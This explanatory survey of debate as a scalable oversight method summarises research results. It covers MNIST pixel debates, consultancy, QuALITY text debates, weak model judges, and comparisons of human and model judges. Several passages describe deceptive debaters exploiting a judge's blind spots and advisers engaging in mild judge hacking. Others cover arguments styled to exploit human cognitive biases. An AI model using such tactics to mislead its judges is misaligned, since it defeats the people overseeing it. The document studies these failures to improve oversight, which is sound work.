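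In the middle column of results, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge's top score went to any wrong digit. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the honest player won only 51.0% of the time. Making the liar commit helps the honest player, who then has only one wrong digit to rule out. If the image is a 5 and the liar has claimed a 6, the honest player can reveal a part of the 5 that a 6 wouldn't have, without also having to rule out a 3. A liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then switch to whichever wrong digit they fit best.

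### How much the opponent adds

The comparison with random pixels makes debate look slightly better than it should. It shows that well-chosen evidence beats arbitrary evidence, but an adviser with no opponent can choose evidence too. A later post, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, reruns the experiment with such an adviser, a setup known as consultancy. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 square cells, so the results aren't exactly comparable with those from 2018. The adviser claims whichever digit it can get the judge to score most highly, true or not, and the post measures how often that claim is right.

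With a frozen judge, stronger advisers gave worse answers. As the adviser went from picking cells at random to picking the best possible ones, the accuracy of its claims fell from 93.5% to 90.4% on ordinary MNIST, and from 94.7% to 72.0% on a version altered to remove the simplest statistical differences between digits. Having an opponent choose half of the cells prevented most of this loss, and the strongest debaters' claims were about 95% accurate on ordinary MNIST and 93% on the altered version.

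But debate hardly improved on an adviser that picks cells at random and bases its claim on the judge's average score over every possible set of four cells. That average was right 93.5% of the time, while the judge named the digit from one random set only 60.6% of the time. Debate gained less than two percentage points over the average on ordinary MNIST and did slightly worse on the altered version. The post concludes that the opponent mainly stops the adviser from finding the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. That is useful, especially when the judge is a learned model with weak spots, but it is much less than the complexity argument implies. The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% in the original experiment shouldn't be read as debate's advantage over a sensible alternative.

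### The lies that worked

In the six-pixel game with committed players, the liar still won on 11.1% of images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. 5s were particularly easy to pass off as 8s, and 4s as 9s.

Irving and colleagues think this probably comes from allowing only non-black pixels. The strokes of a 5 mostly lie where an 8 would also have strokes, so the main difference is the gap on the 5's lower left, where an 8 would be white. Revealing a black pixel in that gap would give an honest player a good reply, but the rules don't let either player reveal one.

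The rule helps explain which lies work, and distribution shift helps explain why they fool the judge. The judge was trained on randomly chosen pixels. If six random pixels all fit an 8, that is decent evidence for an 8, because random pixels from a 5 would often include one that doesn't fit. If a liar picked three of the six because they fit an 8, the six are much weaker evidence, even though the pixels might be identical. The judge's input doesn't show who revealed each pixel or why, so the judge still treats them as a random sample.

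The digits in the MNIST debates come from the same collection as before, but the players create a shift by choosing what to show, and a liar deliberately chooses the cases that the judge handles worst. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a different shift, in which the policy's behaviour changed as it learned and the old labels no longer covered it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) expects a problem similar to the one in the MNIST debates when people review research done by AI systems, because pressure to satisfy the reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

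A judge can learn to allow for this. The rerun also trained judges on cells that the debaters had chosen, updating the judge after each batch of games. In one version of the game, a judge that could tell the two players' cells apart named the digit correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a judge that saw cells chosen the same way but with the two players' cells mixed together. A reward predictor for text debates would normally see who said what, which should help it too.

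### Why the judge stayed fixed

Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge alongside the players would make for a particularly bad test of debate. To correct the judge after each game, the experimenters would have to tell it the true digit. Debate is meant for questions where nobody already knows the true answer, so the experiment would assume what debate is supposed to provide.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* argues for training the judge anyway. The complexity argument assumes a judge limited only by computing power, but a frozen judge has other weaknesses that could make debate look good for the wrong reason. When the judge trained on the debaters' choices and could see their claims, debate's advantage disappeared. On MNIST, the debaters' claims were right at most 94.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the lone adviser's.

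Both positions seem reasonable, because they answer different questions. Freezing the judge shows what happens when nobody corrects its flaws, while training it on the truth shows what the game could achieve with a nearly ideal judge of that size. A reward predictor for debate would be somewhere in between. Its developers could keep updating it with new human verdicts, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robots. They wouldn't need to know the truth to do this, but they would need people whose verdicts are good enough to learn from.

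The MNIST judge learned from correct digit labels rather than human judgments, so the experiment can't show how well a model imitates human judges or what happens when it learns their mistakes. The judge also received only true pixels, so it never had to assess whether a debater's statement was true.

The researchers also chose in advance which debater would be honest. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained well enough would learn to be honest. This holds for the 88.9% of images on which honesty wins, but on the rest a debater trained to win would learn to lie. The set-up also guarantees that the debaters are equally able and that one is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider both conditions doubtful in practice.

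The debaters knew more than the judge but did not have to reason better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses two ways to create a gap between judge and debaters in later experiments with language models. Hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact. Using a less capable model as the judge tests a gap in reasoning ability, but that judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts very noisy.

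### Does a weaker judge need less data?

Irving and colleagues also inferred that a less capable judge needs less training data. The complexity argument and the MNIST experiment are mainly relevant to whether the judge can be less capable, not to how much data it needs.

The theorem lets us choose a suitable judge for each problem, and that judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that the judges in their theory are "limited but free of error". A short program can test whether a number is prime and always be right, but a model that learns to recognise primes from labelled examples might need a great many of them and would probably still get some numbers wrong.

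Even a few mistakes by the judge can make the wrong answer win a debate. Suppose that a learned judge classifies every number from 1 to 16 correctly except 9, which it labels prime. If Alice claims that there are seven primes and splits the ranges as she did before, the judge's error on 9 lets her win. If she truthfully claims six, Bob disputes range after range until they reach 9, insists that it is prime, and wins. With perfect play, the debate settles on seven because that is how many numbers the judge labels prime. The judge therefore rewards the wrong answer to this question every time, even though random testing would put its accuracy at about 94%.

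A similar problem arises in image recognition, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how many more training examples a classifier needs to withstand such changes. In their simplest model, each example consists of *d* measurements, and the two classes form overlapping clouds of points around opposite centres. A single labelled example is enough to train a classifier that errs on at most 1% of ordinary cases. If an attacker may shift each measurement by a small fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to √*d*. With 10,000 measurements, that is on the order of a hundred times as many, leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor. This holds for any learning algorithm, because fewer examples don't contain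 enough information.

The same gap appeared in their experiments on photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did, so a developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have stopped collecting data too early. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers further work on the gap and notes that its size depends on the kind of data. MNIST is an easy case because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearest extreme undoes most small changes. A judge's success under attack on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence about judges of anything more complicated.

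The MNIST debaters could only choose pixels, not alter them, and debaters who argue in words have different options again, so the factor of √*d* doesn't carry over to debate. But in debate too, being right against an opponent seems to be a different goal from being right on average, and it can take far more data even when being right on average is very easy. An image classifier under attack also gets no help, whereas a debate judge has an honest debater to expose the other's tricks, if one of the two is honest. In the rerun on the altered digits, the honest debater's help was worth about 21 percentage points.

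We may also be able to ask questions whose answers don't depend on any one judgement. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the judge's answers are wrong. Counting the primes up to 16 isn't robust, since one mistake changes the total. Checking whether more than a quarter of those numbers are prime is robust to a single mistake, because there are six primes and one mistake still leaves the count above four. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues prove that a checker can rely on spot checks and doesn't need a second debater. They suggest making human judgements more robust by rephrasing the question or taking a majority vote among several people. This should work for careless slips, but a reward predictor that has learned to classify 9 as prime will probably repeat the mistake however often we ask.

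*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for handling a judge's mistakes when nobody can locate them. Bob may overwrite a small share of the judge's answers, and Alice wins only if her case survives. An argument that relies on one of the judge's mistakes then fails, because Bob can correct it. But a true answer that depends on a single judgement fails too. If Bob may overwrite one answer in sixteen, Alice can't defend any exact count of the primes up to 16, including the right one. It isn't obvious how many of the questions people care about could still be settled under this rule.

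Irving and colleagues did not vary the number of labels in the MNIST experiment, so we can't learn from it how many a judge needs. They trained the six-pixel judge on 30,000 batches of 128 masked images, or 3.84 million in all. They could produce this many by hiding different pixels of the same labelled digits, but a human verdict on a debate can't be reused as easily to make more training examples.

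We also can't tell from a judge's accuracy on randomly chosen cases whether it has had enough data. The honest player won 88.9% of debates under the MNIST judge, which was only 59.4% accurate, but lost every debate under the imaginary judge of primes, which was 94% accurate. To find out how many verdicts a reward predictor needs, its developers would have to test it on debates between players who have already searched for its mistakes.

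## Language models as judges of text debates

Unlike the MNIST judge, the judge of a text debate reads false statements and has to decide whom to believe. But in the early experiments with language models, as in the pixel game, the debaters could see something that the judge could not.

### A story the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues built their debates on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens and kept only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They reduced the choices to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the story, and each argued for one answer. The judge read their arguments but not the story.

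A debater could easily win such a debate by inventing a scene. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues used a program to mark quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and instructed the judge to trust only those. They expect debates on other subjects to need their own forms of verifiable evidence, such as experimental data for an argument about physics.

The judges were general-purpose models that worked from a prompt and had no training on debates. They chose the right answer 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 76% of the time after a debate. A strong judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

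In the consultancy condition, the researchers assigned a lone adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time. The judges could ask questions but were right only 54% of the time. A judge who believed every adviser would be right 50% of the time, so these judges could hardly tell good advice from bad.

The researchers also made the debaters and advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. The debate result is encouraging for training debaters on a judge's verdicts, though picking the best of several versions is a much weaker test of a judge than training is.

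### A judge trained on known answers

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training both the debaters and the judge on QuALITY. All of them began as versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts had struggled to engage with each other over several rounds. The winner's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer, and the loser's was the negative of that margin.

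Anthropic trained the judge to choose the correct answer, as given by the answer key, from the question and the two statements. It also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the statements, to see how much a judge could learn from the questions alone. It then tested both judges on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge that reads both statements | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
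| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge gained 4.6 percentage points while the blind judge gained nothing, so it had apparently learned something about weighing arguments. Better arguments can't explain the gain, because every version of the judge faced the same mix of debaters. Stronger pairs of debaters had no clear effect on accuracy. But when the two debaters were unequal, accuracy depended heavily on which was more persuasive, which is a good reason to use two copies of the same model as debaters.

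The update has no consultancy results, so we can't tell how much of the judge's accuracy came from reading both sides. The judge's training also relied on an answer key, which won't exist for the questions that debate is meant for. To address this, Anthropic proposes training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters against it on a task it has never seen. If its verdicts on the new task became reliable, people could train judges on questions that have answer keys and use those judges on questions that don't.

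### A judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried the 2018 plan on a small scale. They trained a judge on human verdicts about debates, froze it, and then trained debaters against it.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from QuALITY. People had judged these transcripts in two earlier studies, one of them by Khan and colleagues. Each label consisted of a person's verdict and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Roughly 10% of the verdicts may have been wrong, but Arnesen and colleagues trained on them anyway, as the developers of a real reward predictor would have to.

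Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with lone advisers 72% of the time, even though only half of them were arguing for the right answer. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on held-out transcripts and better calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, and could read the story. They first learned to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters from transcripts. They then trained through self-play with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The pairs of responses came from branching debates.

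1. One debater writes two alternative opening speeches for its answer, and its opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits into two versions, one for each alternative. In each version, the first debater writes two alternative closing speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four finished debates and gives its confidence in the first debater's answer each time.
4. A closing speech is scored by the judge's confidence in its own debate, and an opening speech by the average over the two debates that contain it.

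Ordinary DPO treats the better speech as an outright winner, however small the difference. Arnesen and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to take the margin into account. If two speeches have scores C₁ and C₂, the debater trains towards preferring the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give 80%, while 0.62 and 0.60 give only 53%.

They collected this data twice, for both answers to 1,252 questions, which took about 20,000 verdicts. People would have needed more than 3,300 hours to give that many verdicts at ten minutes each. Labelling the 1,611 transcripts used to build the judge would have taken at most about 270 hours at the same rate, so the judge saved most of the human time.

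The trained debaters beat the version they started from in 82.5% of debates. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones. The judge hadn't changed, so this gain came from better arguments. The debaters had trained without seeing the answer key. Training lone advisers more did not produce a similar gain.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over debaters and advisers at different stages of training.

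| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single adviser seems to come from judges hearing a case for each answer. Judges were just as accurate with one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, so the replies may add almost nothing. This is some evidence against the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

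One transcript, from a debate about why a family is travelling together, suggests a reason. One debater quotes a woman's plan to build a community and have many babies, and says the family are missionaries. The other quotes a grandfather boasting about his hundred million dollars, and says the family want to make money. Each then accuses the other of misreading the quotation, but the judge can't see the rest of the story, so it has little basis for deciding who is right.

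The opponent may matter more during training. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained ones, whereas advisers quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the trained judge, compared with 0.51 for advisers. So the advisers had partly learned what worked on one particular judge, a mild form of judge hacking, while the debaters mostly hadn't. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same company and may share weaknesses.

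The experiment still falls short of the 2018 plan. The judge was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't read the story. When the debaters' starting model chose a side for itself, it picked the right answer 66% of the time, while the judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a less capable predictor would be good enough, or whether it would need fewer verdicts.

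Arnesen and colleagues also never updated the judge with verdicts on their own debaters. The judge had learned from human and GPT-4 arguments, and at first it sided with the small model's advisers only 36% of the time. They suspect that either weaker arguments or distribution shift caused this. They report how well the judge matched the answer key, but they give no human verdicts on the new debates to compare with its decisions. A fuller trial would use a predictor less capable than the debaters, keep training it on fresh human verdicts, and compare its decisions with people's as the debaters improved.

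### Weak judges with nothing hidden

A judge that hasn't read the story may still reason as well as the debaters, but people who supervise very capable AI systems might also be worse than those systems at mathematics, coding or logic. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) therefore ran debates on nine sets of questions, only three of which hid a text from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, all prompted, with no training on debates.

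Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because its adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a stronger baseline. When the judge couldn't see the text, debate beat this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Results were mixed on the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

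| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. The two judges between them in strength are the best guide to overseeing a stronger model, and their results suggest a small benefit at most.

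An adviser in real use would presumably choose its own answer, so the researchers also looked at cases where the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Its choice was right on 84% of the questions with nothing hidden. Judges found the adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so using their verdicts as a reward would reinforce its mistakes. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

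Changing the prompt mostly failed to improve the judges. Adding six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that does its own reasoning attends less to the debaters' better reasoning. They also point out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and suggest fine-tuning them to judge debates. Arnesen and colleagues did this with some success, but only where the judge couldn't read the story.

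### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which the judge can see the whole problem and no debater has to defend an assigned answer. One model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The judges were prompted and had no training on debates.

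The tasks were 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and use it to produce a new grid with no errors.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. They also tested a judge that saw only the problem and the answer, which is close to how RLAIF usually works.

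Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, that judge is 75% accurate without catching a single mistake. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of a score for "correct" verdicts and a score for "incorrect" ones. Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

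The table shows how often each model could solve the tasks by itself, then two gains in macro-F1, in percentage points. One is the gain from using full debate instead of consultancy. The other is the gain from showing the critic's opening to a judge that would otherwise see only the answer.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over answer only |
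|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs. In the other two, no difference was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

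Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the judge's approvals of wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, wrong approvals fell from 16.0% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.7% under debate. In training, wrong approvals matter more than occasional rejections of good answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat its mistake. Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct answers when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's opening raised Opus's approval of correct answers by 33 points.

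Debate's advantage over consultancy depended partly on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check, which led Qwen3.5-35B to reject many correct answers when there was no critic. A simpler prompt cut the advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using a judge as large as the debaters, with the original prompt, cut it to 3.3. In all these versions, the judge's macro-F1 with full debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while its performance without a critic changed.

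### When the critic is worth hearing

All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this can't explain why debate helped only three judges. The gains instead followed the difference between the critic's macro-F1 and that of a judge who saw only the answer. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen pair's critic was only 0.7 points better. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis.

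The judge also has to check what the critic says. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. Judges in the successful pairs had done so in at least 91% of debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, perhaps because it relied on the critic instead. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but a consistent bias in them is unlikely to produce a drop that large.

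Two of the programming debates show the difference a critic makes. In one, the task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem, found no errors and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge checked it for three nodes, where the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

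In the other debate, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic named this input but misreported the output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for 0. The three-line program had no such rule, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

As in the QuALITY experiments, further rounds of argument added little. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read only the critic's opening or the full debate. Having more text to read also didn't explain the benefit on its own. In the two Qwen pairs, adding a second independent proposer with its own answer and defence did not significantly improve the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

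Errors in the answer key can make an accurate judge look inaccurate. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the tasks. One task said that a range of dates included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the test. An automated review found problems in 646 of the tasks. Anthropic trained its judge on QuALITY's answer key, and a judge trained the same way on BigCodeBench's might have learned to reject correct programs.

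### Using an argument one could not have made

Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight of the puzzles by itself. As a judge, it gave the wrong verdict 24.2% of the time when it saw only a proposed answer, and 8.3% of the time after a debate. It could rarely find the rule behind a puzzle, but it could check someone else's claim about the rule against the example grids. A weak judge must be able to check claims in this way to use arguments it could not have produced.

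A judge's ability to solve problems is a poor guide to its ability to check claims. On its own tasks, gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the problems without help, but it still didn't check a claim about three lines of code. Arguments also seem not to help judges below a certain level at all, as with Gemma 7B. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, however, a weakened judge gained from an extra turn of debate.

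A judge that checks arguments carefully can still be misled by what the critic leaves out. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, and those critics wrongly approved between 7% and 20% of all the answers they saw. Many of these mistakes would carry over into the reward. The critics had also not been trained to win, whereas training a debater on verdicts would favor claims that pass the judge's checks, whether or not they are true.

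Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge before relying on them, to see whether the critic classifies better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Measuring the critic's advantage requires known answers, so developers could measure it only on questions they can already settle, and would have to assume that the result carries over to other questions.

We also don't know whether training on human verdicts would teach a judge to check claims. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained gave its verdict as a probability for each debater's name and was not required to give reasons. It could have learned to predict which arguments persuade people without learning to verify any of them.

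## Human and model judges compared

A reward predictor has to decide as people would, so we need to know whether a model and a person reach the same verdict on the same debate. Researchers have rarely checked this directly. More often they have compared the average accuracy of people with that of models.

### Early results with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued over QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, so nearly all of the judges' accuracy came from what the debaters told them.

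These judges had better conditions than most. They could ask questions, choose when to stop, and see the right answer after every debate. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Moving from 80% to 90% confidence in the right answer therefore more than made up for the penalty for three extra rounds. Even so, in a third of their mistakes, the judges had stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to reply. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation.

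When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suspect that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opposing debater to make a difference.

In Khan and colleagues' 2024 study of debate with more persuasive language models, debate beat consultancy for both human and model judges. The margin for the model judge calls for caution because, according to the speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made consultancy especially easy to beat. People seem more sceptical, though the only figure available for comparison comes from a different task. In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the published breakdown implies that people ended up agreeing with the lone adviser in about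 73% of sessions.

### Ten topics outside most people's knowledge

Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same kind of debate and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten narrower questions about each. Every question had a true statement and a false one. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea. Someone who didn't know that Concorde had flown would probably lean towards the false statement.

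Each judge chose a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study's 507 human verdicts come from five experiments, with 92 people in the ordinary debate condition and 80 in consultancy. About half of those in the debate condition held a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft.

The table shows the share of judges who chose the true statement before and after a debate. The p-values are for the change in that share and are corrected for the number of tests.

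| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not help people. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

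The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is a little too strong. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant at the usual 5% level. Debate most clearly harmed Gemma, a very small model.

### How much depends on the starting accuracy

People started at 41% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while the larger models started at 85% or more. The larger models' training data probably contained the relevant facts, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. People therefore had far more mistakes for debate to correct. They finished at 57.6%, well below every model in the table except Gemma. With only 92 people, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

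Counting the changes of mind gives a fairer comparison than subtracting the averages. The numbers below follow from the published percentages.

| | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 38 of 92 | 162 of 190 |
| Of these, switched to the wrong answer | 4 (10.5%) | 17 (10.5%) |
| Wrong before the debate | 54 of 92 | 28 of 190 |
| Of these, switched to the right answer | 19 (35%) | 5 (18%) |

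People and Claude Sonnet 4 switched away from correct answers at the same rate. If people had started at 85.3% accuracy and switched at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81.5%, which might have suggested that debate harms human judges. Sonnet corrected a smaller share of its mistakes, but it made only 28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The switching rates might also change with starting accuracy, because a judge who already knows most of the answers has only the hardest questions left to correct.

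Carro and colleagues tried to level the starting points by instructing models to hold either the true or the false belief about the general topic. This lowered the accuracy of the five larger models to between 50% and 54%. Debate then significantly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, but the other three barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when it had the true belief and less accurate when it had the false one, so debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief it was given.

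This is hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been persuaded by a bad argument, or it may just have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view. The second explanation doesn't apply to a person who actually believes that supersonic aircraft never existed.

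### The same average with different verdicts

Even if people and models started and finished at the same accuracy, they might be right about different debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and model judges with an ordinary prompt were right 69.8% of the time. Two judges with those scores on the same true-or-false claims could agree on anywhere from 40% to 99.7% of them, so similar accuracy is not enough to conclude that one could replace the other. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 58%.

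Other model judges in the same study were told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. They reached 78.5% accuracy, 8.4 percentage points higher than the human judges. This is useful if the goal is correct verdicts, but they were less successful as imitations of people, because the gap means they must have disagreed with the human judges on at least 8.4% of claims.

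In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which of two suspects in a detective story had committed the crime. The judges hadn't read the story and had to rely on the debaters' account of it. Six language models judged all 68 debates, and 369 people judged one debate each. The researchers planned to compare the two groups but left the comparison out of the paper. They published the models' individual verdicts, along with human accuracy on each story for the 242 people who explained their decision. These data allow a closer look at where human and model verdicts differ.

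| Story | Side accusing the real culprit | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Spoke first | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Spoke first | 66% | 34% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Spoke second | 51% | 71% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Spoke second | 29% | 56% |
| All four | | 53% | 53% |

People and models did equally well on average, but people did best on the stories where the true side spoke first, and the models did best on the other two. A randomly chosen person and model would probably agree on one of these debates only about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

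This comparison is rough because it groups the debates by story, there are only four stories, and the people who explained their verdicts may not be typical. Liu and colleagues had also used the six models' verdicts to choose which debates to keep. Still, a developer who looked only at the bottom row would think these models match human judges perfectly.

### Debates written to exploit human biases

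Liu and colleagues built their debates to find out whether a style of argument could win votes without better evidence. For each story they generated an ordinary debate, then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to the facts it chose for its opening and fits everything else around them.
- Verbosity, with many more words and one extra supporting reason.
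- Jargon, with legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.
- Fallacies, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.

The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes accused an innocent person. This lets us separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each human judge decided a single debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

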